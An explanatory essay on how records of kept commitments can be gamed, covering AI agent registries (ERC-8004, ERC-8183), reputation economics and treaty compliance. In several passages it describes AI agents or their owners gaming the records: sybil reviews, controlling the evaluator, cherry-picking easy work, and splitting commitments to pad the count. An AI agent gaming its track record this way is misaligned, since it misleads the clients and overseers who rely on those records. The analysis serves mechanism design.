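# Gaming records of kept commitments by choosing easy, vague or self-scored obligations

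## What a record of kept commitments shows and what it leaves out

A commitment record is a log of promises and whether they were kept. Lenders and online marketplaces have long kept such logs, and people who build markets for AI agents now keep them too, so that strangers can decide whom to trust. Gaming the record means earning a good one without being reliable, by promising only what is easy, wording a promise so loosely that nothing would break it, or judging for oneself whether the promise was kept. All three are easier when the log hides what was promised, but designers have a good reason to hide it, because a promise usually includes a price.

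Suppose two software agents have each kept 20 out of 20 commitments. The first did errands, such as converting a spreadsheet or booking a meeting room. The second moved 20 companies' payrolls to new software, each over a weekend, with staff going unpaid on Monday if the move failed. A company that wants to move its own payroll sees the same score for both agents. Waiting for more entries doesn't help, since 200 errands out of 200 give the same score as 200 payroll moves out of 200. Waiting may even make the comparison worse, because errands are quick, so the first agent will add entries faster and come out ahead on a plain count.

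A *commitment* is an obligation that an agent (a person, a company or a piece of software) accepts toward another party, the *counterparty*, and that people can later say the agent kept or broke. The *terms* are what the agent owes, by when, at what price, and who judges it. The counterparty knows the terms. An *observer* sees the record but not the terms, and has to decide whether to trust the agent with something new. A *binary record* shows the observer only "kept" or "broken" for each past commitment.

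### Why a log would hide its terms

In a market with few sellers, all of them would earn more if they all kept prices high, but each can also gain by secretly offering one big customer a discount while the others keep their prices up. Rivals who don't know about the discount notice only that they have lost some orders, which could be bad luck, so secret deals gradually bring the high price down. If every transaction price is published, the rivals can see who made the cut and respond with cuts of their own. The discounter gets a few weeks of extra orders and then loses the high price. A seller that expects this doesn't discount. Economists call the result tacit collusion because the sellers don't have to meet or sign anything.

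The reasoning goes back at least to a 1964 article by the economist George Stigler. In *Government-Assisted Oligopoly Coordination?*, Albaek, Møllgaard and Overgaard (1997) describe what looks like an actual case in the Danish concrete industry.

Ready-mixed concrete normally keeps for about two hours in the lorry, so a plant can serve customers only within some twenty miles. Denmark had 115 plants, but typically fewer than five could supply any one customer. Sellers published their list prices, and the two largest, Unicon and 4K, had almost the same ones in each region. Sellers competed mainly through confidential discounts, which averaged between 25% and 31% of the list price over the period the data cover.

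The Danish Competition Council assumed that price secrecy was the problem. A 1990 law required it to promote competition through the greatest possible transparency. In October 1993 it decided to collect actual invoice prices for two grades of concrete from 18 plants in three regions and publish them about once a quarter. For each plant it gave the list price, the average price and the average of the five lowest prices. The Council hoped builders would shop around and prices would fall.

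Between January and October 1994, the average price of the two grades rose 19%, while consumer prices rose 1.9% over the first three quarters of the year. The Council released the January prices on 8 April and the April prices on 5 July. Around Aarhus, the second-largest city, prices changed little before April. Between April and July, they jumped by 20–25% at the four plants competing for the city's customers, then stayed at about that level. The largest discounts disappeared, and prices that had varied by up to 30% around their mean ended up within about 2–4% of it.

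Albaek and colleagues think the obvious rival explanation, a building boom, accounts for little, even though Danish construction was coming out of a deep slump in 1994. Concrete output rose almost 20% that year but stayed below its 1991 level. In 1987, the industry made over 50% more concrete than in 1994 while its plants ran at about 41% of capacity, so they are unlikely to have been short of it in 1994. Cement got cheaper and wages barely moved. Aarhus had no boom of its own either. The figures in their *Supplementary Materials* (1997) show that the floor area of newly started buildings rose about 23% in the county of Aarhus from the first quarter of 1994 to the second, compared with about 75% nationwide.

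The researchers acknowledge that they had no prices from before January 1994 and none from regions where the Council published nothing, so they had no proper comparison group. (The Council held some earlier data and declined to share it.) The closest substitute is to compare regions within the sample. Prices rose much less in Copenhagen, where the published figures covered only half the plants, and in Northern Jutland, where the plants were so far apart that they may have been local monopolies with no close rival to watch. That is roughly the pattern one would expect if publishing prices caused the rise, though three regions are not many. The narrowing of prices around Aarhus seems even harder to attribute to demand alone than the rise. The Council stopped publishing in December 1996, after concluding that list prices and actual prices had moved closer only because actual prices had gone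 up.

List prices had been public all along and did no comparable harm. The Council added *reliable* information about what customers really paid. Albaek and colleagues point out that the concrete makers' trade association could not easily have supplied this, because a firm that gives secret discounts also has a reason to misreport them. Invoices that a public authority collects don't have that weakness. A shared, tamper-resistant log of agents' terms wouldn't either, so prices in such a log would be more useful to a would-be cartel than prices on a website.

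The argument applies only where a few sellers meet repeatedly, because thousands of interchangeable agents would have little to coordinate on. But only a few of Denmark's 115 plants could reach any given building site, and a market for agents could be just as thin within one specialty. Buyers may also want privacy, as when a company doesn't want its competitors to know what it pays for legal research. So a designer who leaves out the terms isn't being careless or evasive.

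### Three facts that disappear with the price

The log loses much more than the price. It no longer shows the *difficulty*, meaning how likely a typical agent is to fail if it tries to keep the commitment, or the *stakes*, meaning what the agent would gain by breaking it and what the counterparty would lose. It also doesn't show who decided that the agent had kept it. The price would have given a rough hint about difficulty and stakes, since people seldom pay $10,000 for an errand. It would have given no hint about the judge, but the judge is part of the terms, which the log omits.

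It's tempting to fold these into one quality, something like "how serious the commitment was". They come apart easily.

Suppose two companies have each lost a customer list and each hire an agent to get it back, and the two jobs differ only in difficulty. Each company would lose the same amount of business without its list, pays the same fee in advance, and will check the result itself. One company has a backup, so its agent only has to copy a file. The other has only a cellar full of old invoices, so its agent has to rebuild the list from those.

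Suppose one agent forwards $5 to a supplier and another forwards $50,000. The steps are the same, and the supplier confirms receipt in both cases. Almost any agent that tries will succeed at either task, but the second agent could have kept the $50,000.

Finally, two agents translate equally hard contracts for equal fees, and an error in either would do equal damage. The first agent's client has its lawyer read the translation and decide whether it is acceptable. The second agent records its own outcome.

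All six of these jobs can produce the same entry, "kept". A label for one of the three facts would leave the other two unknown. For example, an observer who learns that a task was hard still doesn't know whether there was anything to steal or whether anyone independent checked.

Chishti, Oyinloye and Li (2026), in *AgentReputation*, use an invented case to show how such a record can mislead someone choosing between agents. One agent has completed 500 debugging tasks with a 92% success rate, verified by automated tests. A newer agent has done 50 debugging tasks at 88% and 30 security audits at 85%, with the audits reviewed by human experts. A client needs an audit of software that handles $10 million. The first agent has the higher overall count and success rate, but it has no record on audits and has faced only the weaker kind of check. They propose keeping a separate history for each type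 of work and recording how strict the verification was. This accounts for how the work was judged and for part of its difficulty. However, their proposed format for each piece of evidence has no separate place for what was at stake, so an audit of a hobby project and an audit of a $10 million system could still look alike.

### What agent registries record

One log format already in use for AI agents is ERC-8004, a draft standard that De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis (2025) proposed for Ethereum in *ERC-8004*. Ethereum is a public blockchain, a ledger that many computers maintain jointly and no single operator can rewrite. According to *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?* (Xiong, Li and colleagues, 2026), the standard's contracts went live on Ethereum's main network on 29 January 2026 and on two other blockchains, BNB Smart Chain and Base, within days. By 13 May the three had 173,473 registrations.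 Most were placeholders, and only 3% to 15%, depending on the chain, had a valid description file and at least one declared service. The numbers have kept growing, and blockchain-based AI markets had more than 550,000 agent identities by October, according to *AgentValve* (Zhang, Luo and Kate, 2026).

ERC-8004 has three registries. The identity registry gives each agent a number and a link to a description of what it does. The reputation registry collects feedback from clients. The validation registry is meant to hold verdicts from independent checkers, but Xiong and colleagues found no copy of it on a main network by mid-May, so the record for the period they studied consists only of client feedback.

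A feedback entry holds the agent's number, the client's blockchain address, a numerical value with the position of its decimal point, and two free-text tags, such as "quality" or "speed". Quicknode's *ERC-8004 Reputation Registry*, a guide to the deployed version, also lists optional fields, including a link to a file of evidence. The client can later mark an entry as revoked, but it stays visible. Anyone with a wallet can submit an entry, except the agent's owner or an operator the owner has approved.

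The number in this record can be almost anything, including a response time or an amount of revenue, but some clients use it as a binary score. On Base, Xiong and colleagues found 957 entries tagged "miner-vouch", all with the value 1, and 2,946 tagged "trade", all with the value 0. An observer who has only the tag and the number can't tell what anyone vouched for or what happened in the trades.

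The entry also has no field for difficulty or stakes. The lack of a field for stakes is odd because De Rossi and colleagues wanted a system that could serve anything from ordering a pizza to a medical diagnosis, with security in proportion to the value at risk. The evidence file can include proof of payment, which indicates the stakes, but the proof points to a transaction on a public ledger, where anyone can read the exact price. There are coarser ways to publish stakes, though they need some care. In practice, between 98.7% and 100% of entries, depending on the chain, had neither a payment proof nor a link to a task.

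The record at least includes the client's address as an indication of who decided whether the commitment was kept. But the agent's owner can open a second address and write the review from that, as Xiong and colleagues suspect many have done. An earlier draft, which Ethereum hosts, had the agent sign an authorisation for each client when it accepted a task, which tied the feedback to accepted work. The deployed version doesn't require this, so an entry need not correspond to any commitment.

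A companion proposal, *ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026), comes closer to a log of commitments kept and broken. It describes a contract for single jobs. The client locks up the payment, the agent submits its work, and an evaluator whom the client names at the start marks the job as completed or rejected. If nobody acts before the deadline, the job can expire and the client gets the money back. The proposal recommends turning a completed job into a positive ERC-8004 signal and a rejected job into a negative or neutral one.

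This design makes the opposite choice about privacy by putting the job's budget on the public ledger, next to a description of the work. Anyone who traces a signal back to its job, including a competitor, can get a fair idea of what was at stake. The evaluator's address, which may be the client's own, is also public. Even so, a commenter in the *ERC-8183* discussion thread described how the judging can fail while the log looks normal. If one actor controls both the agent doing the job and the evaluator through separate addresses, the job ends as "Completed" and the agent collects the payment, but the client receives nothing.

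## What a kept commitment tells an observer

If we set collusion aside for now and assume that every "kept" in a log is true, an observer still has to decide how much more to trust the agent because of each entry. That depends on how often an unreliable agent would have earned the same entry.

The usual measure is the *likelihood ratio*, the probability of an observation if the agent is reliable divided by its probability if the agent is unreliable. The observer writes the starting belief as odds and multiplies them by the ratio. Someone who thinks one agent in five is reliable starts at odds of 1 to 4. Evidence with a likelihood ratio of 8 raises those odds to 2 to 1, or two chances in three. A ratio of 1 leaves the odds unchanged, and a ratio below 1 lowers them.

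The rest of this section uses invented figures, in which reliable agents keep hard commitments with probability 0.9 and unreliable agents with probability 0.5. For easy commitments, the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.97. The likelihood ratio is therefore 0.9/0.5, or 1.8, for one kept hard commitment and 0.99/0.97, or about 1.02, for one kept easy commitment. If the outcomes are independent, the ratios multiply, so twenty kept hard commitments multiply the odds that an agent is reliable by 1.8^20, or about 127,000, while twenty kept easy ones multiply them by about 1.5.

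A broken hard commitment has a ratio of 0.1/0.5, which divides the odds by five, and three more kept hard commitments make up for it. An agent that kept 18 out of 20 commitments known to be hard has still multiplied its odds by about 1,570, roughly a thousand times the factor for a spotless record on easy work. A broken easy commitment is more informative than a kept one. It divides the odds by three, and it takes about 54 kept easy commitments to restore them.

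Not knowing which commitments were hard makes a record only somewhat less informative by itself. Suppose reliable and unreliable agents both get hard and easy jobs at random, half and half. Reliable agents then keep 94.5% of their commitments and unreliable agents 73.5%, so a perfect record of 20 still multiplies the odds that an agent is reliable by about 152.

A perfect record can mislead an observer when reliable and unreliable agents take different work. In the extreme case, reliable agents take only hard jobs and unreliable agents take only easy ones. A reliable agent then has a 12% chance of keeping all 20 commitments, and an unreliable agent has a 54% chance. A perfect record therefore multiplies the odds that the agent is reliable by about 0.22, which makes it evidence that the agent is unreliable.

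| What the observer knows about the work | Record | Odds multiplied by | Chance the agent is reliable, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All hard | 20 of 20 | about 127,000 | over 99.99% |
| All hard | 18 of 20 | about 1,570 | 99.9% |
| Random half-and-half mix for everyone | 20 of 20 | about 152 | 99.3% |
| All easy | 20 of 20 | about 1.5 | 60% |
| Hard if the agent is reliable, easy if not | 20 of 20 | about 0.22 | 18% |

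The reversal in the last row requires a good deal of sorting, though not complete sorting. If unreliable agents do only easy work, a perfect record counts against an agent's reliability once hard jobs make up more than about 22% of what reliable agents do. The record still counts in the agent's favor, though possibly only slightly, if unreliable agents take hard jobs even 15% of the time. An observer who doesn't know these proportions can't tell whether "20 out of 20" is nearly conclusive evidence of reliability or slight evidence against it.

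The arithmetic also overstates the evidence from long records. If an agent did the same job 20 times with the same software, the outcomes aren't independent, so they provide much less evidence than 20 independent outcomes would. And "reliable" has to mean reliable at the kind of work now on offer because, as Chishti and colleagues note, competence doesn't transfer dependably from one type of task to another.

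### Would agents really sort themselves like this?

The case against the perfect binary record has three premises, all open to objection: observers see only "kept" or "broken", agents choose their commitments, and both kinds of agent can find commitments they will keep.

In many markets, observers see more than outcomes, and agents may then behave quite differently. *Why Genius Leads to Adversity* (Katok and Siemsen, 2011) reports a laboratory experiment with 192 participants in Cologne. Some played agents, who were assigned to be highly capable or less capable and chose between an easy and a difficult option. Others played principals, who in the main version saw whether the agent succeeded and how likely each kind of agent was to succeed at the chosen option. In one set of probabilities, highly capable agents succeeded at the difficult option 90% of the time and less capable agents 5%, while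 at the easy option the rates were 100% and 50%. Success at the difficult option therefore multiplied the odds that an agent was highly capable by 18, while success at the easy option only doubled them. Agents chose the difficult option far more often when their pay depended on the principal's estimate of their capability than when it didn't. So a concern for reputation doesn't always push agents toward easy work, though it does when difficulty is hidden.

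The premise holds for any log that hides its terms, whatever the reason, though one could also deny that the terms need hiding. In *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs*, Chiu, Zhang and van der Schaar (2025) built AI-Work, a simulated gig market in which language models bid for jobs. When the platform revealed the previous round's winning prices, the agents undercut one another, and winning bids fell on average from 71% to 61% of the client's budget across a range of set-ups. Danish concrete prices rose after publication, so the effect of publishing prices evidently depends on the market.

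The length of a record is evidence even when the log shows only outcomes. *Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) points out that taking on more tasks can help an agent's reputation because each one can add a review to its history. In the running example, 200 kept commitments on work known to be easy multiply the odds that the agent is reliable by about 59. But if reliable agents take the hard work and unreliable agents take the easy work, the same 200 out of 200 divides those odds by about three million. A longer record of kept commitments strengthens the evidence for or against the agent, but an observer who sees only outcomes can't tell which.

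*Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2023) models a market in which the main signal is the length of a firm's record. A firm is either honest, and always supplies high quality and never deletes an entry, or opportunistic, and can supply low quality and easily delete the evidence. Customers see the entries that remain but not how many are missing. They expect opportunists to have shorter good records, so they treat a long one as a sign of honesty. Unfortunately, this makes every short record suspect, including an honest newcomer's. When firms can expect to operate for a very long time, a convincing record takes so long to build that an opportunistic firm gains almost nothing from the chance to build a reputation.

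An agent's owner can't delete entries from ERC-8004, but can abandon an agent with a bad record and register a new one. *Tempting the Agent* (2026) notes that where identities are cheap to register, one owner may also run several agents at once. An unreliable agent doing easy work has a 54% chance of keeping all of its first 20 commitments. If an owner runs three such agents, there is about a 90% chance that at least one will have a perfect record, which the owner can advertise.

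**Language model agents can choose their commitments.** In AI-Work, an agent sees the type and budget of each job on offer and either submits a ranked list of bids or spends the round training. At round 30 of one experiment, Chiu and colleagues swapped the budgets so that a badly paid type of job became a well-paid one. Agents prompted to reason about their own skills, their rivals and the long run moved 12.5 percentage points of their bidding to the newly valuable work, compared with 3.6 points for agents with a standard prompt. They drifted back to their old specialty when established rivals beat them to the new work. This shows agents choosing work by what they expect to gain from it, but not choosing easy work to protect a score. AI-Work gives them less reason to do that, because it keeps a separate reputation for each type of job and rates the quality of the result.

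Easy work usually pays less, so padding a record with it costs money. That sometimes helps, but it can also sort agents so that a perfect record is evidence of unreliability. Suppose clients pay only for kept commitments, all jobs take equally long, and a hard job pays $100. A reliable agent can expect to earn $90 from the hard job, and an unreliable agent $50. If an easy job pays $60, they can expect about $59 and $58 from it. The reliable agent therefore earns more from hard work and the unreliable agent more from easy work, so they choose different jobs even if neither considers its reputation. With the same probabilities of success, this happens whenever easy jobs pay between about $52 and $91.

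The objection is stronger when easy jobs pay less than $52, since both kinds of agent would then earn more from hard work. But at $40 an unreliable agent gives up only about $11 a job by sticking to easy work, or about $220 over 20 jobs. It may accept that loss if the record gets it hired for something large. The timing of payment also matters. If clients paid in advance, the loss would rise to $60 a job, because the agent would collect the $100 for a hard job whether or not it delivered.

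**Both kinds of agent can find commitments they will keep.** This may not hold for a very incompetent agent, which might fail at errands too. A long enough record of easy work will eventually expose such an agent, but it takes about 29 kept easy commitments to give as much evidence as one kept hard one. Some markets, such as payroll transfers, may also have no easy work to offer.

But "unreliable" covers dishonesty as well as incompetence. A competent agent that means to cheat when it would benefit can keep any promise it chooses to keep. It does as well as an honest agent on commitments it has no reason to break, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and repetition won't help an observer tell the two apart. It can make such promises as easily as a state can sign a treaty that requires only what the state was going to do anyway.

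### A Reputation for Honesty

*A Reputation for Honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2020) formally models the competent cheat. A firm that cares about the future deals with an endless series of consumers, each of whom meets it once. In each period the firm privately learns its production cost and which levels of quality it can supply, then announces what it intends to supply. The consumer hears the announcement and can look up whether the firm kept its word in every earlier period, but not what it had promised. Then the consumer decides whether to trust the firm while the firm decides what to deliver. This is a binary record in the sense used here, except that the consumer also knows the current promise.

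The firm may be *honest* or *opportunistic*, and consumers don't know which. The two types have the same costs and abilities. An opportunistic firm announces and delivers whatever it likes. An honest firm always delivers what it announced, but it chooses its announcements to earn as much as it can, and it can promise very little.

In the example, quality is either high or low, and high quality is cheap to produce on some days and costly on others. A consumer who withholds trust gets a payoff of 0.

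| What the firm delivers | Firm's payoff if the consumer trusts it | Firm's payoff if not | Consumer's payoff from trusting |
|---|---|---|---|
| High quality on a cheap day | 1 | −1 | 2 |
| High quality on a costly day | −1 | −3 | 2 |
| Low quality on any day | 2 | 0 | −2 |

A consumer should trust the firm if high quality is at least as likely as low. The firm would like to promise high quality on days when it is cheap to supply, have consumers believe it, and earn 1, then openly promise low quality on costly days and earn 0. If 80% of days are cheap, it averages 0.8. A firm with a reputation for *always* supplying high quality would average only 0.6, because it would have to deliver on the costly days too. A reputation for keeping promises is therefore more profitable, if consumers will believe the promises.

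Honest firms may not promise high quality even on days when it is cheap to deliver. Fudenberg and colleagues show that there is an *equilibrium*, meaning that nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour, in which both types of firm announce low quality every day and deliver it, and consumers never trust any announcement. If consumers did hear a promise of high quality, they would conclude that the firm was opportunistic and about to break it. An honest firm that made the promise on a cheap day would be distrusted, have to deliver anyway, and lose 1. Its log would gain one more "kept", which would look the same as all the others. An opportunistic firm gains nothing from a false promise that nobody believes. Consumers also never see evidence against their suspicion, because honest firms have learned not to make the promise.

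Every firm in this market has a perfect record and earns nothing. Both types of firm keep every promise with certainty, so each entry in a record has a likelihood ratio of exactly 1, and consumers believe the same thing after a thousand entries as they did at the start.

Their Theorem 2 generalises the example. If the firm can choose any of its actions in every period and cares enough about the future, and observers see only whether it kept its word, then there is an equilibrium in which both types earn a low payoff. In games like this one, where quality is costly and trust is valuable, that payoff can be as low as the firm's *minmax value*, the lowest payoff the other players can force on it. But the same market can also have equilibria in which consumers believe promises and firms keep them, and a binary record doesn't guarantee which kind the market will end up in.

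Publishing the old promises doesn't guarantee that agents will start promising more. Fudenberg and colleagues can also construct low-payoff equilibria when consumers see everything the firm has ever announced and done, as long as all its actions are always available. In the example, consumers would see the firm repeatedly promise low quality and deliver it. It would help them to know that the commitments had been trivial, but they would still have no experience of honest firms promising anything better. If a firm did make and keep a better promise, they could still regard it as an opportunist that happened to deliver that time.

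Theorem 1 guarantees a sufficiently patient firm a near-ideal average if the firm can occasionally supply only high quality and occasionally only low quality, and consumers can't tell when. For example, a contractor who falls ill can't do good work that day, and a factory expecting an inspector doesn't dare do bad work. If each restriction applies on 1% of days, and 80% of days are cheap, the firm averages at least about 0.78 in *every* equilibrium, against the ideal of 0.8. With these restrictions, the binary record is enough to rule out the bad equilibrium.

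The reason is that an honest firm must now sometimes promise high quality because that is all it can supply, so a consumer who hears the promise can't take it as proof of dishonesty. Suppose that after hearing it, she thinks there is a 20% chance that the firm is honest, and expects an opportunistic firm to keep such a promise one time in five. She then puts the chance of high quality at 36% and doesn't trust the firm. If the firm delivers, the odds that it is honest rise fivefold, from 1:4 to 5:4. A later consumer who hears the same promise, and has the same view of opportunistic firms, puts the chance of high quality at 64% and trusts the firm.

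The proof generalizes this. Whenever consumers distrust a promise, they must think the firm fairly likely to be an opportunist about to break it, so a kept promise raises their opinion of the firm by at least some minimum amount. This can happen only a limited number of times before they stop distrusting its promises. The limit depends on how suspicious they were initially and how rare the restricted days are, but not on how patient the firm is. A firm that cares enough about the future can therefore accept the bad periods and collect the gains afterwards, though it may have to care a great deal if the restricted days are very rare.

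Consumers may never find out which type of firm they are dealing with. An opportunistic firm can earn the same guaranteed payoff by keeping its promises, and as long as it does, consumers are right to trust it. Being right to trust a firm is a more modest aim than knowing whether it is honest, but it's arguably the one that matters to someone about to hire an agent.

The published version of *A reputation for honesty* (Fudenberg, Gao and Pei, 2022) allows for firms that break promises they meant to keep. Its example is Lincoln Electric, which in 1992 promised to share its domestic profits with its workers and then lost the money in newly acquired foreign operations. The guarantee still holds if firms usually know, when they promise, what they will be able to do. It also holds despite some errors in the log.

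The 2022 paper also gives an example of a low-payoff equilibrium with a fully visible history when some actions are occasionally unavailable, which the three economists didn't know how to construct in 2020. In it, an opportunistic firm earns 1.75, although it could earn nearly 2 if its promises were always believed. With a binary record, a firm builds its reputation just by keeping its word. When everyone can see the promises as well, it also has to promise the sort of thing an honest firm would, which may not suit its business. But under fairly mild extra conditions, the guarantee still holds if each consumer can see what happened in a limited number of past periods.

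The model assumes many conditions that may be absent from a log of AI agents. It has no vague promises or self-scored performance, and it can't be used to estimate how often real markets fall into the bad equilibrium. But it does show that the binary record was missing occasions when honest agents take on demanding commitments whether or not it suits them.

### Assigning some of the commitments

Illness and inspections create those occasions in the model. A platform could create them deliberately by assigning each agent some of its work at random. This is an inference from the theory, and neither version of the paper proposes or tests it. The results depend on consumers believing that honest firms make every kind of promise at least occasionally, and random assignment is one way to make that true.

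Assignment would also deal directly with the selection problem. If everyone's draw is half hard jobs and half easy ones, each kept assignment multiplies the odds by about 1.29, so five multiply them by 3.5 and twenty by 152. If the draw contains only hard jobs, five kept assignments multiply the odds by about 19. The log would have to show which entries were assigned and the overall mix of the draw, but not the terms of any single job.

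Later observers need that mark to separate assigned work from chosen work. But if the current counterparty knows which commitments are assigned, a hard commitment that an agent volunteers for can look as suspicious as ever, and the bad equilibrium may come back. In the model, it matters that consumers can't tell a forced promise from a free one. Adding the mark only after the job is finished might solve this, though nobody has proved that the guarantee would still hold.

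*Reputation Building under Observational Learning* (Pei, 2020) offers the nearest theoretical support. In its model, buyers see what earlier buyers chose but only a few of the seller's past actions, and they can learn so slowly that even a patient seller gains nothing from building a good reputation. Pei finds that a regulator can restore the incentive by inspecting a small random fraction of products and certifying the good ones, since a certificate proves that quality was high. Warning buyers only about the bad ones doesn't work, because a product without a warning may simply not have been inspected. For a commitment log, this suggests publishing the assigned commitments that agents kept as well as those they broke. The parallel is loose, however, because Pei's result requires a certificate that low-quality products can never obtain, and the unreliable agents in the running example keep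 half of their hard commitments.

Agents would also try to get around assignment. If they could refuse a draw without penalty, they would refuse the hard jobs and again be selecting their own work, so the log would have to include refusals. If they could recognise an assigned job, they could take special care over it and cut corners elsewhere. This is an example of agents optimising against evaluation procedures, which Chishti and colleagues warn about. Random assignment would also expose clients to unreliable agents. With the figures used here, an unreliable agent fails half of the hard jobs it draws, so a platform would probably have to compensate clients whose jobs it assigns at random, or pay for test jobs that nobody depends on.

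## Easy and self-set commitments

An agent that picks its own commitments can build a perfect record by promising only what it was going to do anyway. Knowing how easy each commitment was would help observers, but "easy" can mean two things, and a label for one wouldn't cover the other.

A commitment can be easy because it has low difficulty or because it has little *depth*, which is how far the agent must depart from what it would otherwise have done. For example, a translation service that usually delivers within an hour, which few rivals can match, might promise a new client delivery within two. The promise is difficult by the standards of the trade but has almost no depth, because the service can carry on as before. A data broker's promise not to resell a client's customer list has low difficulty, since anyone can refrain from selling a list, but it is deep if the broker would otherwise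 have sold it.

If both keep their promises, the translation service has shown that it is fast, because a slow service would have failed. That is worth knowing even though the promise didn't change what the service did, but a fast, dishonest service would have succeeded too. The broker has shown no skill, but it has given up money to keep its word, assuming somebody checked. A kept commitment is evidence of competence if it was difficult, and its depth makes it evidence that the agent will keep a promise when it would rather not.

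### An orchestra that plays easier pieces

Much of the thinking about depth comes from an argument over treaties. By the early 1990s, several scholars had noticed that states generally kept their international agreements, although other states rarely punished violations. Some concluded that punishment had little to do with compliance. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, replied that the record couldn't support this conclusion, because states choose which treaties to sign.

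They imagine a school board member who wants to know whether cuts to music teaching have done harm. She attends 15 concerts in her own district, where orchestras now rehearse 75% less, and 15 in a rival district that made no cuts. She counts few mistakes in either district and concludes that rehearsals don't make orchestras better. But the orchestras that rehearse less may be playing easier pieces, such as Haydn instead of Mahler. States can also choose treaties that are easy to keep, so a low count of violations doesn't show how well they would comply with a more demanding treaty.

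The analogy is about difficulty, but Downs and colleagues measure treaties by depth, meaning how far a treaty moves a state from what it would have done without one. Nobody can observe that alternative, so they suggest comparing the treaty's requirements with the situation at signing or with a projection of the earlier trend. The two baselines can give very different answers. If a country's emissions were already falling by 3% a year, a promise to cut them by 10% over five years looks fairly deep compared with the level at signing, but the trend alone would have cut them by about 14%.

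Their model of tariffs explains why states might avoid deep treaties. In it, two countries would each charge a 100% tariff without an agreement. Both gain if both cut tariffs, but each would gain more by cheating while the other complied. The only deterrent is the threat that the other country will abandon the treaty for a while. To prevent cheating on a 5% cut, each side must expect two periods of this punishment. Larger cuts require longer punishments, and even a permanent return to high tariffs can't sustain a cut of more than 37.19%.

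The temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefit of the treaty. In the quadratic version of the model in Downs and colleagues' appendix, doubling a small tariff cut roughly doubles what each country gains from the treaty but quadruples what it could gain by cheating. The punishment for cheating is limited, because countries care less about distant losses. Downs and colleagues use a discount factor of 0.95, so a loss next period matters 95% as much as the same loss now. Losing the treaty for two periods is then as bad as losing about 1.85 periods' benefit today, and losing it forever is as bad as losing 19. Once cheating is worth more than 19 periods' benefit, no threat to leave the treaty will stop it. The 37.19% figure depends on the payoffs they chose, but some ceiling will exist wherever temptation outgrows the benefit in this way.

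Two governments that dislike punishing each other will therefore sign something like the 5% treaty and keep it. An observer learns little from this about whether either could be trusted to make a 30% cut.

### How deep were real treaties?

Arms control offers some good examples of shallow agreements. The interim agreement from the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks froze the number of land-based missile launchers when the United States was building none, and it let the Soviet Union finish those it had under construction. The second round, SALT II, required cuts in launchers but allowed the total number of nuclear weapons to grow by 50–70%. Downs and colleagues also class the Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, as shallow, because most of the cuts in emissions came before states had ratified it.

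The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was far more ambitious than SALT, and its members broke it much more. It allowed them to convert battle cruisers into aircraft carriers of up to 33,000 tons, but the American carriers *Lexington* and *Saratoga* came out closer to 36,000. Japan's *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced. If a record showed only whether each treaty was kept or broken, this one would look like a failure next to SALT.

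One exception to this pattern is the Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START), which cut the delivery vehicles it covered by about 30% and warheads by 40%, with no provision for enforcement. Downs and colleagues accept that such cases exist, but add that this one may be shallower than it looks, because the Soviet political system that built the weapons was gone and its successor might have cut them anyway. That's plausible, but if a critic can reclassify any awkward case by changing the guess about what would have happened without the treaty, depth needs a more systematic measure.

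*Enforcement and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Downs, 1998) describes how Downs and two colleagues scored the depth and strength of enforcement of 50 multilateral environmental agreements that the United States had signed. Ten named a specific sanction, either a fine or enforcement through domestic courts or agencies. Another 35 had no enforcement provisions or only nonbinding arbitration, and five were too ambiguous to classify with confidence. The researchers estimated depth from published accounts of how much states had changed their behavior since signing. The correlation between depth and strength of enforcement was 0.74, where 1 would be a perfect match.

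The figure supports the idea that demanding agreements need enforcement, but less strongly than it might seem to. Downs himself calls the depth measure crude. It also records the change states made, not the change they promised, so a demanding treaty that states signed without penalties and then ignored would have scored as shallow. The correlation could therefore arise partly because enforcement makes states do more, even if they were just as willing to sign demanding treaties without it. That would still be a reason to value enforcement, but the correlation isn't direct evidence that states avoid deep commitments when enforcement is weak.

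### The case for taking compliance at face value

Downs and colleagues call their opponents the "managerial" school because its members treat violations as problems to manage rather than offenses to punish. Chayes and Chayes (1993) argue for the school's position in *On Compliance*.

Chayes and Chayes argue that officials can't constantly recalculate the costs and benefits of every treaty, so following the agreed rule becomes routine, and anyone inside a ministry who proposes breaking it has to make a strong case. Treaties also tend to suit the states that sign them. Negotiations often last years and involve many agencies in each country, and governments may change their view of their own interests along the way. Once they have signed, they feel bound. Chayes and Chayes use the treaty that limited American and Soviet missile defenses as an example. If the Soviet Union had built a forbidden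 system, the United States would have reacted far more angrily than if the same system had been legal, and cooperation in other areas would have suffered too.

On this view, most breaches aren't calculated. They happen because the wording was unclear, the government lacked the money or staff to comply, or circumstances changed during the years that compliance took. Help, clarification and openness address these problems better than threats, which do little. Even a weak treaty can be worthwhile, because it may lead governments to take the problem more seriously and accept stricter rules later.

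It's a reasonable account of why governments keep ordinary promises, and the last point is a good defense of starting small, including for an untested agent. But Chayes and Chayes also say that states needn't sign agreements that don't suit them, and that they may settle for looser terms when they doubt that everyone will comply. Downs and colleagues worry about this same selection. The two sides mainly disagree about what would happen if commitments became more demanding, and a record of undemanding commitments can't show which side is right.

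Oil tankers are a useful test because both sides cite them as evidence. Until 1978, the rules limited how much oil a ship could discharge at sea, and discharges ran from three to more than thirty times the legal limit. Regulators then began requiring tankers to have separate ballast tanks, which cost money and took up cargo space. Compliance was almost perfect. The managerial school can point out that a tank is much easier to inspect than a discharge in mid-ocean. Downs and colleagues point out that ports could detain a ship without the right certificate, which cost the operator about $20,000 a day. Probably both mattered, since inspectors had to be able to detect violations and owners needed a reason to comply. The case shows that almost all agents can keep a costly commitment, but not that they would have done so without a penalty.

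Chayes and Chayes also doubt that anyone can calculate an overall rate of compliance. They ask how to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Counting borders gives three kept obligations and two broken ones. Counting days at each border would give thousands of kept obligations and make Iraq's record look very good. An AI agent could inflate its record in the same way. It might log a promise to keep a server running for a year as one commitment or as 365, and choosing 365 would give it 364 extra chances to add a "kept".

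### Kept without effect, broken with effect

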